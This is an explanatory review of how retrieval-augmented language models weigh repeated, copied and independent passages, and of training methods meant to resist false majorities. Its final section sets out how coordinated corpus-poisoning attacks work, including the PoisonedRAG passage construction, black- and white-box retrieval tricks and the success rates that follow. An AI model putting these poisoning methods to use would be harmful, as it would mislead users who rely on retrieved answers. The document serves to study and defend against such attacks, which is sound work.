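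### Repetition, speakers and separate observations

Newspaper names and varied wording only hint that sources are independent. Zhang and colleagues instead stated in the prompt which observation each message came from. In their fictional scenarios, a trusted record gives the state of something at 10:00, such as which cabinet holds a binder, and later messages report a different state. The model must say which state the evidence better supports for 14:00. Messengers relay observations accurately and add nothing to them.

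Four versions of each scenario separate three kinds of repetition. In the first, one messenger passes on an observation once. In the second, the same messenger passes it on twice. In the third, two messengers each pass on the same observation, and in the fourth, they pass on two independent observations. Zhang and colleagues measured how each step changed how often the model chose the newly reported state. The table gives the changes in percentage points for eight of the models, across 300 closely matched scenarios.

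| Model | Same messenger repeats it | A second messenger passes it on | The second messenger has a separate observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | −2.7 | +7.3 | +34.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.0 | +5.7 | +58.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | +4.3 | +14.0 | +26.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.0 | +8.3 | +20.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | +6.7 | +35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +17.3 | +9.7 | +27.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | +2.7 | +1.3 | +75.0 |
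| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | +42.3 |

A model that counted only observations would have zeros in the first two columns and a positive number in the third. GPT-5.4 comes closest to this pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 gave copies substantial weight. Repetition and a second messenger together moved its choices by 27 points, as much as a separate observation did. GPT-6 Sol chose the reported state much less often after the same messenger repeated it. That is also a mistake, but it hinders an attacker who relies on verbatim copies.

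These models give a claim's origin much more weight than Llama 3.2 and phi4 did. The prompts may account for part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues trace every message to a numbered observation and set the messages against a trusted earlier record, whereas the newspaper prompts contained no competing claim. In an ordinary RAG system, the language model gets neither the numbered observations nor the trusted record.

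Independence can matter in one prompt but have almost no influence on a model's choices when a stronger cue is present. In another part of the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues varied the independence of the observations together with their quality and the past accuracy of the sources. Independence moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 0.7 points, while past accuracy moved them by 94.3.

A rule for weighing evidence made three Qwen models respond more to independent observations, but it did not stop them from giving weight to repeated reports of the same observation. Zhang and colleagues gave the models an organised list of the evidence, and then the same list with the rule. The rule covered several cues and included a warning that repeated reports of the same evidence are not independent corroboration. Over all 500 scenarios, adding the rule raised the effect of a separate observation by 19 to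 22 points in each model. The effect of a second messenger with the same observation, which should have fallen to zero, fell only from 11.8 to 8.2 points in Qwen3.5-9B and rose by about a point in the two larger models.

### Diminishing returns

The number of reports also matters less as it grows. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured this through the probabilities that models assign to answers, which reveal smaller changes than the answers themselves. Let L₀ be the logarithm of a model's odds for a proposed answer against the true one before any message arrives. They describe the odds after a message proposing that answer as roughly

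L₁ = b·L₀ + t,

where t is the push from the message and b is the weight the model keeps on its earlier view. Under Bayes' rule, b is 1 and t is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. In nine models working on multi-step arithmetic, b was between 0.20 and 0.65, so every model gave its earlier view too little weight.

A second message acts on the odds that the first has produced:

L₂ = b·L₁ + t₂ = b²·L₀ + b·t₁ + t₂.

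The second message therefore shrinks the first one's contribution. Suppose b is 0.5, each message has a push of 4, and L₀ is 0. The log-odds are then 4 after one message, 6 after two and 7 after three, and they never exceed 8. Bayes' rule would give 4, 8 and 12 for independent messages. The formula also implies an order effect, since only the latest message keeps its full push.

To test this, Kawada and Kellis combined a calculator-style tool result with a sentence from a user, in both orders, on 300 problems per model. In all nine models, the second message added less than it would have alone. For two messages of equal strength, their estimates imply that the second adds 29 to 61 percent as much as the first. Later messages had more influence in every model, as predicted. The formula is only approximate, because seven models discounted the second message less than the formula predicts, and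 two Llama models with 70 billion parameters discounted it more.

According to Shao and colleagues' calculations, discounting of this size would suit moderately dependent sources. But the arithmetic prompts did not indicate how the two messages were related. The models seem to discount because each message partly overwrites what came before, which would make them undervalue independent confirmation too.

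Identical repeats added even less. Kawada and Kellis showed models a tool message with a wrong value one, two, four or eight times. Between one showing and eight, the average shift in log-odds fell from 28.0 to 24.1 in Llama-3.3-70B and rose from 42.7 to 46.3 in Qwen3-8B. The largest increase was from 22.6 to 28.6, in the small Gemma-4-E4B.

This seems to contradict the newspaper experiment, in which three copies persuaded phi4 of most claims, but the two designs differ. The repeated messages came from one tool, which is more like one newspaper reprinting a report, and Llama 3.2 also ignored repetition in that case. A single tool message was already overwhelming, since even the smallest average shift, 14.6, multiplies the odds by about two million. The arithmetic test is therefore weak evidence about cases where the first report leaves a model undecided, which is when extra copies can change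 the answer.

### Memory and plausibility

Copies have much less effect when a question concerns something the model learned in training. Metales and colleagues also tested 80 false claims that contradicted known facts. Three copies raised phi4's acceptance of these claims from 7 to 24 percent, Flash's from 6 to 31 and Pro's from 6 to 16. What the models had learned hindered acceptance of true updates to known facts about as much. Three copies raised acceptance of these updates only from 5 to 20 percent in phi4, from 6 to 39 in Flash and from 6 to 11 in Pro. An obscure subject such as the Tarn Bridge is closer to the invented people, for whom the reports were almost the only evidence.

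Language models hold to their remembered answers more strongly when the subject is famous. Given one passage supporting its remembered answer and one contradicting it, Xie and colleagues found, GPT-4 kept that answer about 80 percent of the time for the most popular subjects in PopQA, compared with 65.4 percent overall. Experiments on famous subjects will therefore tend to understate the effect of repeating a claim across passages, which will be strongest for invented subjects.

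Some false answers are also more plausible to a model than others before it reads anything. Kawada and Kellis identified each model's most frequent wrong answer to an arithmetic problem and compared it with other wrong answers about as far from the correct one. When a message proposed a wrong answer, Gemma-4-31B accepted its usual error 65.4 percent of the time and the comparison answers 6.4 percent of the time. The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models accepted their usual errors 99 percent of the time and the comparison answers 63 to 66 percent of the time. An attacker might therefore need fewer passages to promote a wrong answer that the model already tends to give, though none of these studies varied plausibility and the number of copies together.

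Whether a model accepts a claim also depends on whether the passage makes sense. In older experiments that replaced a name in a genuine passage, models kept giving the answer they had learned in training. Xie and colleagues did the same with a sentence that then called London the capital of the United States and placed the Washington Monument there, and ChatGPT still answered Washington. When ChatGPT wrote a whole new passage supporting the false answer, models usually accepted that answer. A fair test of repetition therefore has to keep the claim and the quality of the text fixed while varying the number of reports, as the newspaper experiment did.

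### Position in the prompt

Extra copies also change where each claim appears. Copies of a passage score almost the same against a question, so a retriever is likely to place them next to each other, and they can fill the first or last places. Xie and colleagues gave models one passage supporting the model's remembered answer and one supporting a rival answer. Llama2-7B favored the second passage, choosing its remembered answer 33.3 percent of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8 percent when it came second. ChatGPT favored the first passage, but less strongly, and order made little difference to GPT-4.

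Newer models still differ in how passage order affects them. Zhang and colleagues reversed the order of the earlier record and the later reports while leaving the stated times unchanged. Putting the reports first made Qwen3.5-27B choose the reported state 43.7 points less often and InternVL3.5-14B choose it 39.4 points more often, while GPT-6 Sol's choices moved by 0.2 points. The shift for Qwen3.5-27B was far larger than the effect of repeating a message or adding a second messenger. If an experiment always put the majority's passages last, a model's preference for later passages could look like counting. Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by shuffling the passages in their tests of quantity.

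Order effects also depend on the rest of the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues added text with no evidential value, the effect fell from 41.8 to 16.0 points in Qwen3.5-27B over all 500 scenarios, but rose from 16.7 to 34.9 in Qwen3.5-9B. Order can therefore determine an individual answer, even though Cuconasu and colleagues found that no arrangement is reliably better.

### Do stronger models count copies less?

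Larger or more capable models are not steadily better at discounting copied claims. In the newspaper experiment, Pro made the best use of information about origin, but copies still moved it from "unsure" to "true" when "unsure" was an allowed answer. Extra copies had little effect on Flash only because it already accepted 93 percent of claims on one report. Among the proprietary models that Zhang and colleagues tested, copies had almost no effect on GPT-5.4 but considerable effect on Claude Opus 4.7. Kawada and Kellis also found no consistent trend with size. If both messages were equally strong, the second lost 42 percent of its effect in Qwen3-4B, 52 percent in Qwen3-14B and 39 percent in Qwen3-32B.

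Some of the apparent resistance to repeated claims in stronger models comes from better memory. GPT-4 kept its remembered answer more often than ChatGPT when more passages supported the rival answer, but this is little evidence of how it would treat copies on a subject it knew nothing about.

Claude Opus 4.7 correctly matched messages to their original observations, and described the quality of those observations, in 97.4 percent of cases, yet it still gave weight to copies. Failure to understand where messages came from is therefore not the main obstacle. Kawada and Kellis found a similar gap in logic puzzles, where twelve models adopted 93 to 100 percent of the proposed solutions that they had rejected when asked only to check them. A model may thus correctly identify that three passages share one source and still answer as if they came from three.

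## How training teaches a reader to follow the majority

Training is one explanation for why models count copies even when they recognise them. If the most repeated answer in the training examples is nearly always correct, a reader can do well by counting, without learning what makes a passage trustworthy.

### A rule that fits the training data

Developers often fine-tune a reader, which means that they continue training a released model on examples of the task. Each example has a question q, k passages d₁ to d_k and a reference answer y. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss

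L = −log p(y | q, d₁, …, d_k),

where p is the probability that the reader gives to the reference answer. The loss is close to 0 when the reader is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. Any feature of the passages that predicts the reference answer lowers the loss, whether or not it has anything to do with truth. (The loss also treats one answer as the only right one, even when a question has several.)

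Suppose a developer wants to train a reader to cope with false passages. The developer takes five passages that date the Tarn Bridge to 1931 and changes the year in one of them to 1934. One reader picks the most common year. Another identifies the passages from dependable sources and picks their year. Both pick 1931, and if both give it a probability of 0.98, both have a loss of −ln 0.98, or about 0.02. If every training example is like this one, the loss does not favor the second reader over the first.

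The table shows how the counting reader does on this example and two others. The reader assigns a probability of 0.98 to the most repeated year and 0.02 to the runner-up.

| Years in the five passages | Counting reader picks | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1931, 1931, 1931, 1931, 1934 | 1931 | 0.02 |
| 1931, 1931, 1934, 1934, 1934 | 1934 | 3.91 |
| 1931, 1931, 1934, 1928, 1937 | 1931 | 0.02 |

Three of the five passages are false in each of the last two rows, but counting fails only when the false passages agree. A training set can therefore contain many false passages and still reward counting, if each false passage gives a different wrong answer.

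How the developer chooses which passages to corrupt also matters. If each of the five passages has an independent 20 percent chance of being false, three or more will be false in 5.8 percent of examples. If those false passages agree, the counting reader's average loss rises from 0.02 to about 0.25. The higher loss creates some pressure toward a better rule during training, but only that 5.8 percent of examples provides it.

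Research on other shortcuts suggests that such proportions matter. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) names two factors: how often training examples contradict the shortcut, and how easy the shortcut is to learn. Counting passages is probably easy to learn because it requires no knowledge of sources, though the paper did not test this strategy. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) reports a similar effect in retrievers, which came to favour early or late text depending on whether the relevant text in their fine-tuning examples was near the beginning or the end. This happened with all eight base models, and evenly mixed examples weakened the preference.

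Released models already respond to copies, so fine-tuning on passages with a true majority may only preserve an existing tendency to count passages. None of this evidence shows that fine-tuning creates that tendency.

### Do trained readers track frequency?

In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) looked for this habit in Atlas, an early model trained to use retrieved text. Atlas read 20 Wikipedia passages for each question and chose from a fixed list of answers. The researchers ranked those answers by how often each appeared in the passages. An average rank of 0 for Atlas's choices would mean that it always chose the most frequent answer.

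The average rank was 0.09 for the smaller version of Atlas and 0.08 for the larger, so both versions usually gave one of the most frequent answers. Hagström and colleagues also asked for each fact in several wordings. In the smaller version, the average rank was 0.06 when two wordings produced the same answer and 0.19 when they produced different ones, so Atlas was less consistent when it departed from the most frequent answer.

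Either counting answers or reading the passages well could produce this result. The correct answers had an average rank of 0.07, so a reader that understood every passage perfectly would have scored about the same as Atlas. Separating the two explanations requires passages in which the most frequent answer is wrong, and this is seldom the case in ordinary Wikipedia passages.

Training sets can also lack examples in which the passages don't help. *TriageRAG* (2026) reports that a reader fine-tuned only on passages containing the answer learns to trust whatever it is given. In specialised fields, where retrievers often miss useful passages, that reader did worse than a model with no retrieval. An earlier method, SimRAG, filtered its training examples to improve their quality, but the filter removed examples that could have taught the reader when to distrust its passages. Readers trained on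 mixtures that kept some of these examples, in two cases about a fifth of the total, did about as well as the model without retrieval or better. These experiments concern missing evidence rather than false evidence, but in both cases the training data lacks examples where the rule the model learns fails.

### Training on false passages

The obvious remedy is to put false passages into the training data. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Why So Gullible?*, did this with FiD, a reader that encodes each passage separately before combining them. They made false passages by replacing the correct answer with a random name of the same type, such as one basketball player with another. They then added a small classifier, the discriminator, that predicts from the encoding of a passage whether someone has altered it. Training minimised the sum of three losses:

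L = L_qa + L_bce + L_contra.

L_qa is the usual loss on the answer. L_bce penalises wrong predictions about individual passages, and L_contra pushes the scores of altered and original passages apart, which helps because originals are far more common. Unlike the answer loss, the last two terms directly train the model to learn about the passages themselves.

In a second experiment, GPT-3.5 rewrote passages for training and the stronger GPT-4 rewrote passages for testing. The table gives the percentage of 256 questions from Natural Questions that FiD answered correctly when given five passages per question.

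| Retrieved passages altered | Names swapped: FiD | With discriminator | GPT-4 rewrites: FiD | With discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 15% | 44.5 | 51.6 | 50.8 | 52.0 |
| 25% | 41.8 | 43.0 | 39.1 | 41.4 |
| 35% | 28.1 | 38.3 | 28.5 | 30.1 |

The discriminator helped with swapped names, and on a larger test set the gain was a steadier 4 to 6 points. It helped much less with rewritten passages, by only three to six questions out of 256, although gains on rewritten passages reached 12.2 points on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. One likely reason for the difference is that swapping names leaves traces. In a sample, 27.5 percent of the swapped passages were no longer consistent. In one, Patrick Denham founded Victoria's Secret with his wife, Gaye Raymond, because the swap had changed the husband's name and kept hers. The sampled GPT-4 rewrites had no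 such mismatches. A discriminator can do well on swapped passages by spotting careless editing, which is another shortcut, and an attacker who writes a passage from scratch leaves no such traces.

Hong and colleagues altered at most 35 percent of the retrieved passages, an average of 1.75 out of five. False passages may still have outnumbered true ones on many questions, because only 146 of 320 sampled passages could be altered. If that proportion held throughout, about three-quarters of the alterable passages were false at the 35 percent setting. But the study varied only the number of false passages, not whether they agreed on one wrong answer, so it did not test a coordinated majority.

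Tu, Su and colleagues (2025) did test one in *RbFT*. For each question, a small Llama model invented one wrong answer and then rewrote the retrieved passages to support it. Tu and colleagues replaced each of five passages with its false version with a set probability of 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent. Some training examples instead used unhelpful passages, which were either on the right topic but lacked the answer or on an unrelated topic. At a probability of 40 percent, three or more of the five passages are false in 32 percent of cases. If all five probabilities were equally common, 60 percent of the training examples with false passages had a false majority.

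Tu and colleagues fine-tuned two 3-billion-parameter models on two tasks at once. In defects detection, the model labels each passage as helpful, related but unhelpful, irrelevant or incorrect. In utility extraction, it answers the question from the corrupted set, with the true answer as the target. Both tasks use the usual objective of making the correct output more probable. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over three question sets.

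| Rate of false passages | Llama | Llama with RbFT | Qwen | Qwen with RbFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43.8 | 48.4 | 41.8 | 45.4 |
| 40% | 32.8 | 44.2 | 30.4 | 40.4 |
| 100% | 9.0 | 33.8 | 8.9 | 25.1 |

Training on sets of passages where the majority agree on a false answer can teach a model not to follow such majorities. A reader that followed the majority would do very badly in the last row, as the original models did. After training, both models did better with five false passages than the original models did with no passages, when Llama scored 26.5 percent and Qwen scored 20.8 percent.

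It is less clear what the models learned instead. With five irrelevant passages, the trained Llama was right 28.2 percent of the time, less often than with false passages. Tu and colleagues suggest that text on the right subject helps a model recall what it already knows. But the rewriting may have left clues to the true answer, and where a question offers two options, a reader that recognises a false passage can choose the other option. The same Llama model wrote the false passages for both training and testing, so the readers may have learned to recognise its style. Because the results are averages for each rate, they do not show how the readers perform when three passages are false and two are true.

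*ReliableRAG* takes another route and involves no training. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, use a language model to break each document into short statements of the form subject, relation, object. A language model also gives each statement a credibility score η, based on whether the things it names exist and whether the stated relation between them holds. The method then ranks statements by

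R = α·Φ + (1 − α)·η,

where Φ measures how relevant the statement is to the question and α is 0.4. It builds chains of reasoning from the highest-ranked statements and answers from those. Agreement between documents does not enter into the score.

The tests used questions that require several steps of reasoning, with 10 or 20 documents per question. Jiang and colleagues had a language model write misleading documents and added one per question in the main test and up to three in others, so false documents were never a majority. One was enough to cut an ordinary Llama reader's accuracy on HotpotQA from 49.9 to 19.3 percent, so this reader was clearly not counting documents. Most of the other documents do not address the question directly, which is probably why few of them supported a competing answer. With ideal credibility scores, *ReliableRAG* raised accuracy to 53.4 percent or more. When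 a language model produced the scores, the better variant of *ReliableRAG* reached 40.3 percent, below the ordinary reader's 49.9 percent without the false document.

The comparison also included readers that other researchers had trained to handle unreliable context. With one misleading document, Self-RAG, which learns to assess its own retrieval, answered 18.3 percent of HotpotQA questions correctly, and Knowledgeable-R1, which learns to balance memory against context, answered 26.8 percent. These readers were built on different models, so the figures are weak evidence about which training method is best, but neither method fully protected its reader from a single misleading document.

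### Repeated text against credible sources

Schuster and colleagues tested whether a reader follows the number of sources or just the amount of repeated text. They gave 13 models a table from a government agency that gave one value, such as a person's nationality, along with social media accounts supporting a different value. For each model, they measured how far the additional support moved the probability of the answer, compared with a baseline of one table from each side.

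| Support for the rival value | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 |
| One account, with the table printed twice | 30.0 |
| Two accounts, both named above a single table | 6.2 |

Printing the social media table twice made every model prefer social media to the government agency, whether the copies were attributed to one account or two. Attributing a single copy to two accounts did not have this effect, so the models were responding mainly to repeated text, and a second source added little. Repetition had an even stronger effect when neither side had a named source, as is the case for the passages many RAG readers receive.

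Schuster and colleagues first tried an instruction to assess the credibility of the sources and ignore simple repetition. It reduced the effect, but in most cases not enough to restore the original preference. They then trained Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models in the study, to answer as if the repetition were absent. The method needs two copies of the model. The teacher, f_t, stays fixed, and the student, f_s, learns. Each training example consists of a prompt U, in which each table appears once, and a prompt R, which repeats one of the tables. The loss is

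L = 0.2·D(f_t(U) ‖ f_s(U)) + 0.8·D(f_t(U) ‖ f_s(R)),

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's answer probabilities are from the teacher's. The first term keeps the student close to the original model when nothing is repeated. The second makes the student respond to the repeated version as the teacher responds to the unrepeated one. No one has to decide which value is true, and because the repeated table is chosen at random, counting does not help the student predict its target.

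The training data covered 12 fictional people, places and organisations, with newspapers and private individuals as sources. The tests covered 361 others, with government agencies and social media users as sources. In the tests, the trained model also received a prompt telling it to consider credibility. When a government agency contradicted a table with no source, the shift caused by repetition fell by 79.2 percent, from 45.9 to 9.55 points, and the model kept 72.5 percent of its original preference for the agency. When the agency contradicted social media, the shift fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points, and the preference for the agency rose from 3.4 to 9.1.

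The effect of the training thus carried over to new subjects and new types of source. It is unknown whether it carries over to ordinary passages, since the repeated tables were identical and the model only had to choose between two options. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicates would have worked just as well in their setting. But an attacker would reword each passage, which defeats simple deduplication and may defeat this training too.

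### Training on known origins

A reader should ignore copies but still respond to new evidence. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to do both, using prompts that give the origin of every report. Each prompt contains a yes-or-no question, the starting odds, each source's past record and a set of reports. A report is either a new observation or a relay of an earlier one.

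Bayes' rule gives the exact answer for every prompt. If a source has been right c times and wrong w times, and nothing else is known about its reliability, one observation from it multiplies the odds by (c + 1)/(w + 1). One observation from a source that has been right seven times and wrong three times therefore turns even odds into 2 to 1. Relays of that observation leave the odds at 2 to 1, however many there are. An observation from a second source with the same record raises them to 4 to 1. If the first source makes the second observation too, the odds rise only to 3.6 to 1, because both observations depend on the same uncertain reliability.

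Huang and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini to give the right probability for individual prompts, and the models did this well on the kinds of prompt they had trained on. But after eight relays of an observation, their log-odds had moved by an average of 1.01 and 1.11, when they should not have moved at all. A shift of 1 turns odds of 2 to 1 into 5.4 to 1. In closely matched prompts that added either a relay or a new measurement, the models reproduced only about 3 and 7 percent of the difference that Bayes' rule requires.

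This failure comes from the training data, which contained seven kinds of prompt. In all seven, every report was a new observation, so the rule "each further report is further evidence" fitted the data perfectly, just as "choose the most repeated answer" fits a training set with one false passage in five. Using correct probabilities as targets did not prevent the shortcut, because no example contradicted it.

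The full method, called LQET, adds penalties that compare the model's responses to related prompts:

L = L_task + 4·L_inv + 2·L_update + L_order.

L_task is the loss on individual prompts. L_inv penalises any change in the model's answer when a relay or an irrelevant report is added. L_update penalises the model when a new observation shifts its log-odds by too much or too little, including when relays come before the observation. L_order penalises different answers to the same reports in a different order. With these penalties, the shift after eight relays fell to 0.09 in Qwen and 0.12 in Phi, and both models reproduced more than three-quarters of the required difference between a relay and a new measurement. They responded to single new observations about as accurately as before, so they had not just learned to ignore additional reports.

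LQET trains on 13 kinds of prompt, some of which contain relays, so part of the improvement may come from training on relays at all rather than from the penalties. Huang and colleagues note this difference between LQET and the simpler method. Training the simpler method on relays, with the correct probability for each, would show how much the penalties add.

### The price on honest collections

There is a good case for letting the reader follow the majority. In a collection that hasn't been poisoned, the majority is usually right, as the ranks of the correct answers in the Atlas study suggest. A reader trained to resist the majority may become more accurate under rare attacks but less accurate on ordinary questions.

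Let p be the share of questions for which every retrieved passage is false, and suppose that the passages for all other questions are clean. If training costs d points of accuracy on clean questions and gains g points on poisoned ones, it raises average accuracy when p·g > (1 − p)·d, that is, when

p > d/(d + g).

Tu and colleagues trained further versions of their models that allow a rough estimate. The table gives Llama's accuracy after three types of training.

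| Llama's training | Clean passages | Five false passages |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting defects, and answering from clean passages | 49.7 | 22.7 |
| Answering from corrupted passages | 42.7 | 30.3 |
| Detecting defects, and answering from corrupted passages | 48.4 | 33.8 |

Compared with the first row, training only to answer from corrupted passages loses 7.0 points on clean questions and gains 7.6 on poisoned ones, so it helps overall only if more than 48 percent of questions are poisoned. Adding defects detection reduces the loss to 1.3 points and increases the gain to 11.1, which lowers the threshold to about 10 percent. For Qwen, the same combination loses 0.1 points and gains 8.7, so the threshold is about 1 percent. Differences this small in the losses could easily be due to chance, so the thresholds are only rough. They do suggest that the loss on clean questions depends heavily on whether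 the model also learns to judge passages.

Average accuracy is also a poor measure of the harm an attack does, because it weights every question equally, while attackers choose the questions where a false answer is most valuable to them. An operator might reasonably give up a point of accuracy on bridge dates to protect answers about medicines, even if the attack rate is far below these thresholds.

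The training by Schuster and colleagues has a different drawback. It brought the influence of two social media accounts with a table each closer to that of two accounts named above a single table, which was already small before training. This is an improvement if the two accounts are copies, but if they are independent, a reader that discounts the second table loses most of the evidence their agreement provides. Huang and colleagues largely avoided this loss because their prompts correctly identified every relay, which the passages in an ordinary RAG system do not.

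## How coordinated poisoning wins the majority

An attacker who wants to change the answer to one question only needs to influence the passages retrieved for it, and a handful of planted passages can fill most of those places. To test *PoisonedRAG*, Zou and colleagues planted five passages per question in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million. In the black-box setting, eight language models gave the target answer to between 88 and 99 percent of the questions.

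### Two conditions for a planted passage

The attack must meet two conditions. The retriever has to rank the planted passage among the top k for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the passage has to lead the reader to the target answer (the generation condition). Zou and colleagues check the generation condition by giving a language model the false text as its only context. They reason that text that works alone is more likely to work beside other passages.

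The two conditions can conflict. The question itself, planted as a passage, would rank very high but contain no answer. A plausible paragraph that dates the Tarn Bridge to 1934 might convince a reader but rank sixth. Zou and colleagues therefore join two pieces of text,

P = S ⊕ I,

where ⊕ means that one follows the other. I is a text of about 30 words that states the false answer as fact, and S raises the retrieval score. A language model writes I, and the attacker asks for new versions until one of them produces the target answer. With GPT-4 as the writer, this took between 1.2 and 2.7 attempts on average.

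The content of S depends on what the attacker knows about the retriever. In the black-box setting, S is simply the question, on the assumption that nothing is more similar to a question than the question itself. In the white-box setting, the attacker uses the retriever's parameters to look for the wording S′ that maximises

Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(S′ ⊕ I)),

the similarity between the question and the whole passage. The search starts from the question and replaces words in it. It takes about 26 seconds per passage and leaves an opening that reads as gibberish.

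Zou and colleagues also planted each piece on its own. The table gives the results in the black-box setting, with PaLM 2 as the reader and k = 5. "Places" is the percentage of the five retrieved passages that were planted. MS-MARCO is a set of questions with passages from the web.

| Planted text | Natural Questions: places | ASR | HotpotQA: places | ASR | MS-MARCO: places | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
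| S only (the question) | 100 | 3 | 100 | 6 | 100 | 2 |
| I only (the false text) | 48 | 69 | 99 | 100 | 36 | 57 |
| S and I | 96 | 97 | 100 | 99 | 89 | 91 |

Passages containing only the question filled every place in the retrieved results but almost never produced the target answer. The false text alone, which is ordinary misinformation with nothing added to aid retrieval, took fewer than half the places on Natural Questions and still produced the target answer for 69 percent of questions. Putting the question in front of the false text mainly wins the remaining places, and it was unnecessary on HotpotQA.

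Knowing the retriever helped the attacker little, so an operator gains little protection by keeping it secret. Across the eight readers, ASR on Natural Questions was 94 to 99 percent in the white-box setting and 88 to 97 percent in the black-box setting. On MS-MARCO, the white-box attack did worse with several readers, falling to 74 percent with one. Zou and colleagues suspect that the word replacements slightly damage the passage's meaning, and that a readable question at the start also helps persuade the reader.

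The attacker does not have to guess the user's exact words either. When GPT-4 rephrased the target questions, the planted passages' share of the retrieved passages on Natural Questions fell from 96 to 83 percent, and the attack success rate fell from 97 to 87 percent. The planted passages also rarely appear for other questions, where they might expose the attack. Among 1,000 untargeted questions, black-box passages reached the top five for 0.3 percent and changed none of the answers.

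Some of these success rates are slightly too high, because the scoring only checks whether the target appears in the answer. GPT-4 set some of the false claims it wrote in "an alternate universe", and a reader that repeated such a claim with its caveat and then gave the true answer still counted as fooled. When people judged the answers, the success rate against GPT-4 as a reader on Natural Questions only dropped from 97 to 92 percent.

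### From a few passages to most of the context

Five planted passages among the 2,681,468 in the Natural Questions collection, about two in a million, took 96 percent of the places in the context. This is possible because a retriever keeps the k passages with the highest scores rather than a representative sample, so a planted passage competes only with the best genuine passages on the same question.

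Suppose the three planted passages about the Tarn Bridge score 0.86, 0.83 and 0.77, and the five best genuine ones score 0.80, 0.74, 0.71, 0.69 and 0.66. The top five then consists of the three planted passages, the archive's entry and the newspaper article. To get at least one planted passage into the top five, the attacker needs the best of them to beat the fifth-best genuine passage, at 0.66. To get all three in, the attacker needs the weakest to beat the third-best genuine passage, at 0.71. Winning a majority is therefore harder than getting a single passage retrieved. A few more good passages about the bridge could raise both thresholds, but even a million passages about other subjects would not change them.

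Li and colleagues measured how often an attacker clears each threshold. For each of 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters generated a plausible wrong answer and three short encyclopedia-style passages supporting it. The same model also answered the questions using the retrieved passages. In one version of the test, the researchers inserted the false passages directly among 50 candidates, from which a second retriever picked the top five. In the other, the false passages first had to be retrieved by a keyword search of the full collection. The results for each version pool four runs.

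| | Inserted among the candidates | Indexed in the full collection |
|---|---|---|
| At least one planted passage in the top five | 94.1% | 76.6% |
| All three in the top five | 52.9% | 19.9% |
| All three, as a share of exposed questions | 56% | 26% |
| ASR on exposed questions | 57.6% | 51.3% |

The attacker wins a majority much less reliably than the *PoisonedRAG* results suggest. When three planted passages had to get through the keyword search, all three reached the reader for only one question in five. One likely reason is that, unlike the black-box passages in *PoisonedRAG*, these do not begin with the target question. The number planted also differs, since five passages can form a majority of the top five even if two of them are not retrieved, while three can do so only if all of them are retrieved.

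Better retrieval can help a little. Li and colleagues replaced the second retriever with one that reads the question and each passage together, which is slower but usually more accurate. The attack success rate on exposed questions fell from 55.8 to 47.0 percent. A poisoned passage written to answer the question is relevant to it, so a retriever that is better at finding relevant text cannot be expected to exclude it.

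The last two rows of the table fit poorly with the idea that the attack works by winning a majority. The share of exposed questions with a planted majority fell by more than half, while ASR on those questions fell by only about six points. Even if every planted majority had succeeded, they could account for only about half of the successes in the right-hand column, so most of those successes must have involved just one or two planted passages.

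### Why the first passage matters most

Li and colleagues kept each question and its genuine evidence the same and varied only the number of planted passages, from zero to three, in four runs of more than 500 questions each. Without this control, comparing questions by poison occupancy would be misleading, because those with three planted passages among their results may also be harder and have little good evidence. In a similar test, Zou and colleagues varied how many of the five retrieved passages were planted. The table gives ASR in percent, using the black-box results for *PoisonedRAG*.

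| Planted passages in the context | Li and colleagues, Natural Questions | *PoisonedRAG*, Natural Questions | *PoisonedRAG*, HotpotQA | *PoisonedRAG*, MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 48.4 | 48 | 54 | 44 |
| 2 | 54.3 | 76 | 64 | 65 |
| 3 | 57.8 | 84 | 78 | 84 |
| 4 | – | 90 | 88 | 93 |
| 5 | – | 100 | 100 | 99 |

In the controlled test, the first passage raised ASR by 42.0 points, the second by 5.9 and the third by 3.5. The first accounts for 82 percent of the total rise. These figures also fit the ASR of 51.3 percent observed for the fully indexed collection. If 26 percent of exposed questions have three planted passages and the rest have one or two, the controlled test predicts an ASR of between 51 and 55 percent.

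Part of the explanation is that, without a planted passage, nothing in the context is likely to support the attacker's particular wrong answer, and a reader will seldom produce it by chance. The 6.4 percent rate with no planted passages is probably as high as it is because the reader was the same model that had proposed the wrong answers as plausible. The first planted passage makes the target answer available, and later ones only add support for it.

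Genuine passages that support the correct answer are also often scarce. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, took 50 questions from Natural Questions and had a language model judge how many of the top five passages from an unpoisoned collection supported the correct answer. For most questions, fewer than three did. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the Qwen reader answered only 32.8 percent of questions correctly from clean passages. For many of the questions it missed, a single planted passage may have been the only text in the context that answered the question directly, so it would not have had to outnumber any correct passages.

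Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested a defense that supports this explanation. With one *PoisonedRAG* passage per question and GPT-4o-mini as the reader, ASR on Natural Questions fell from 69 percent to 14 percent when they expanded the context with correct knowledge.

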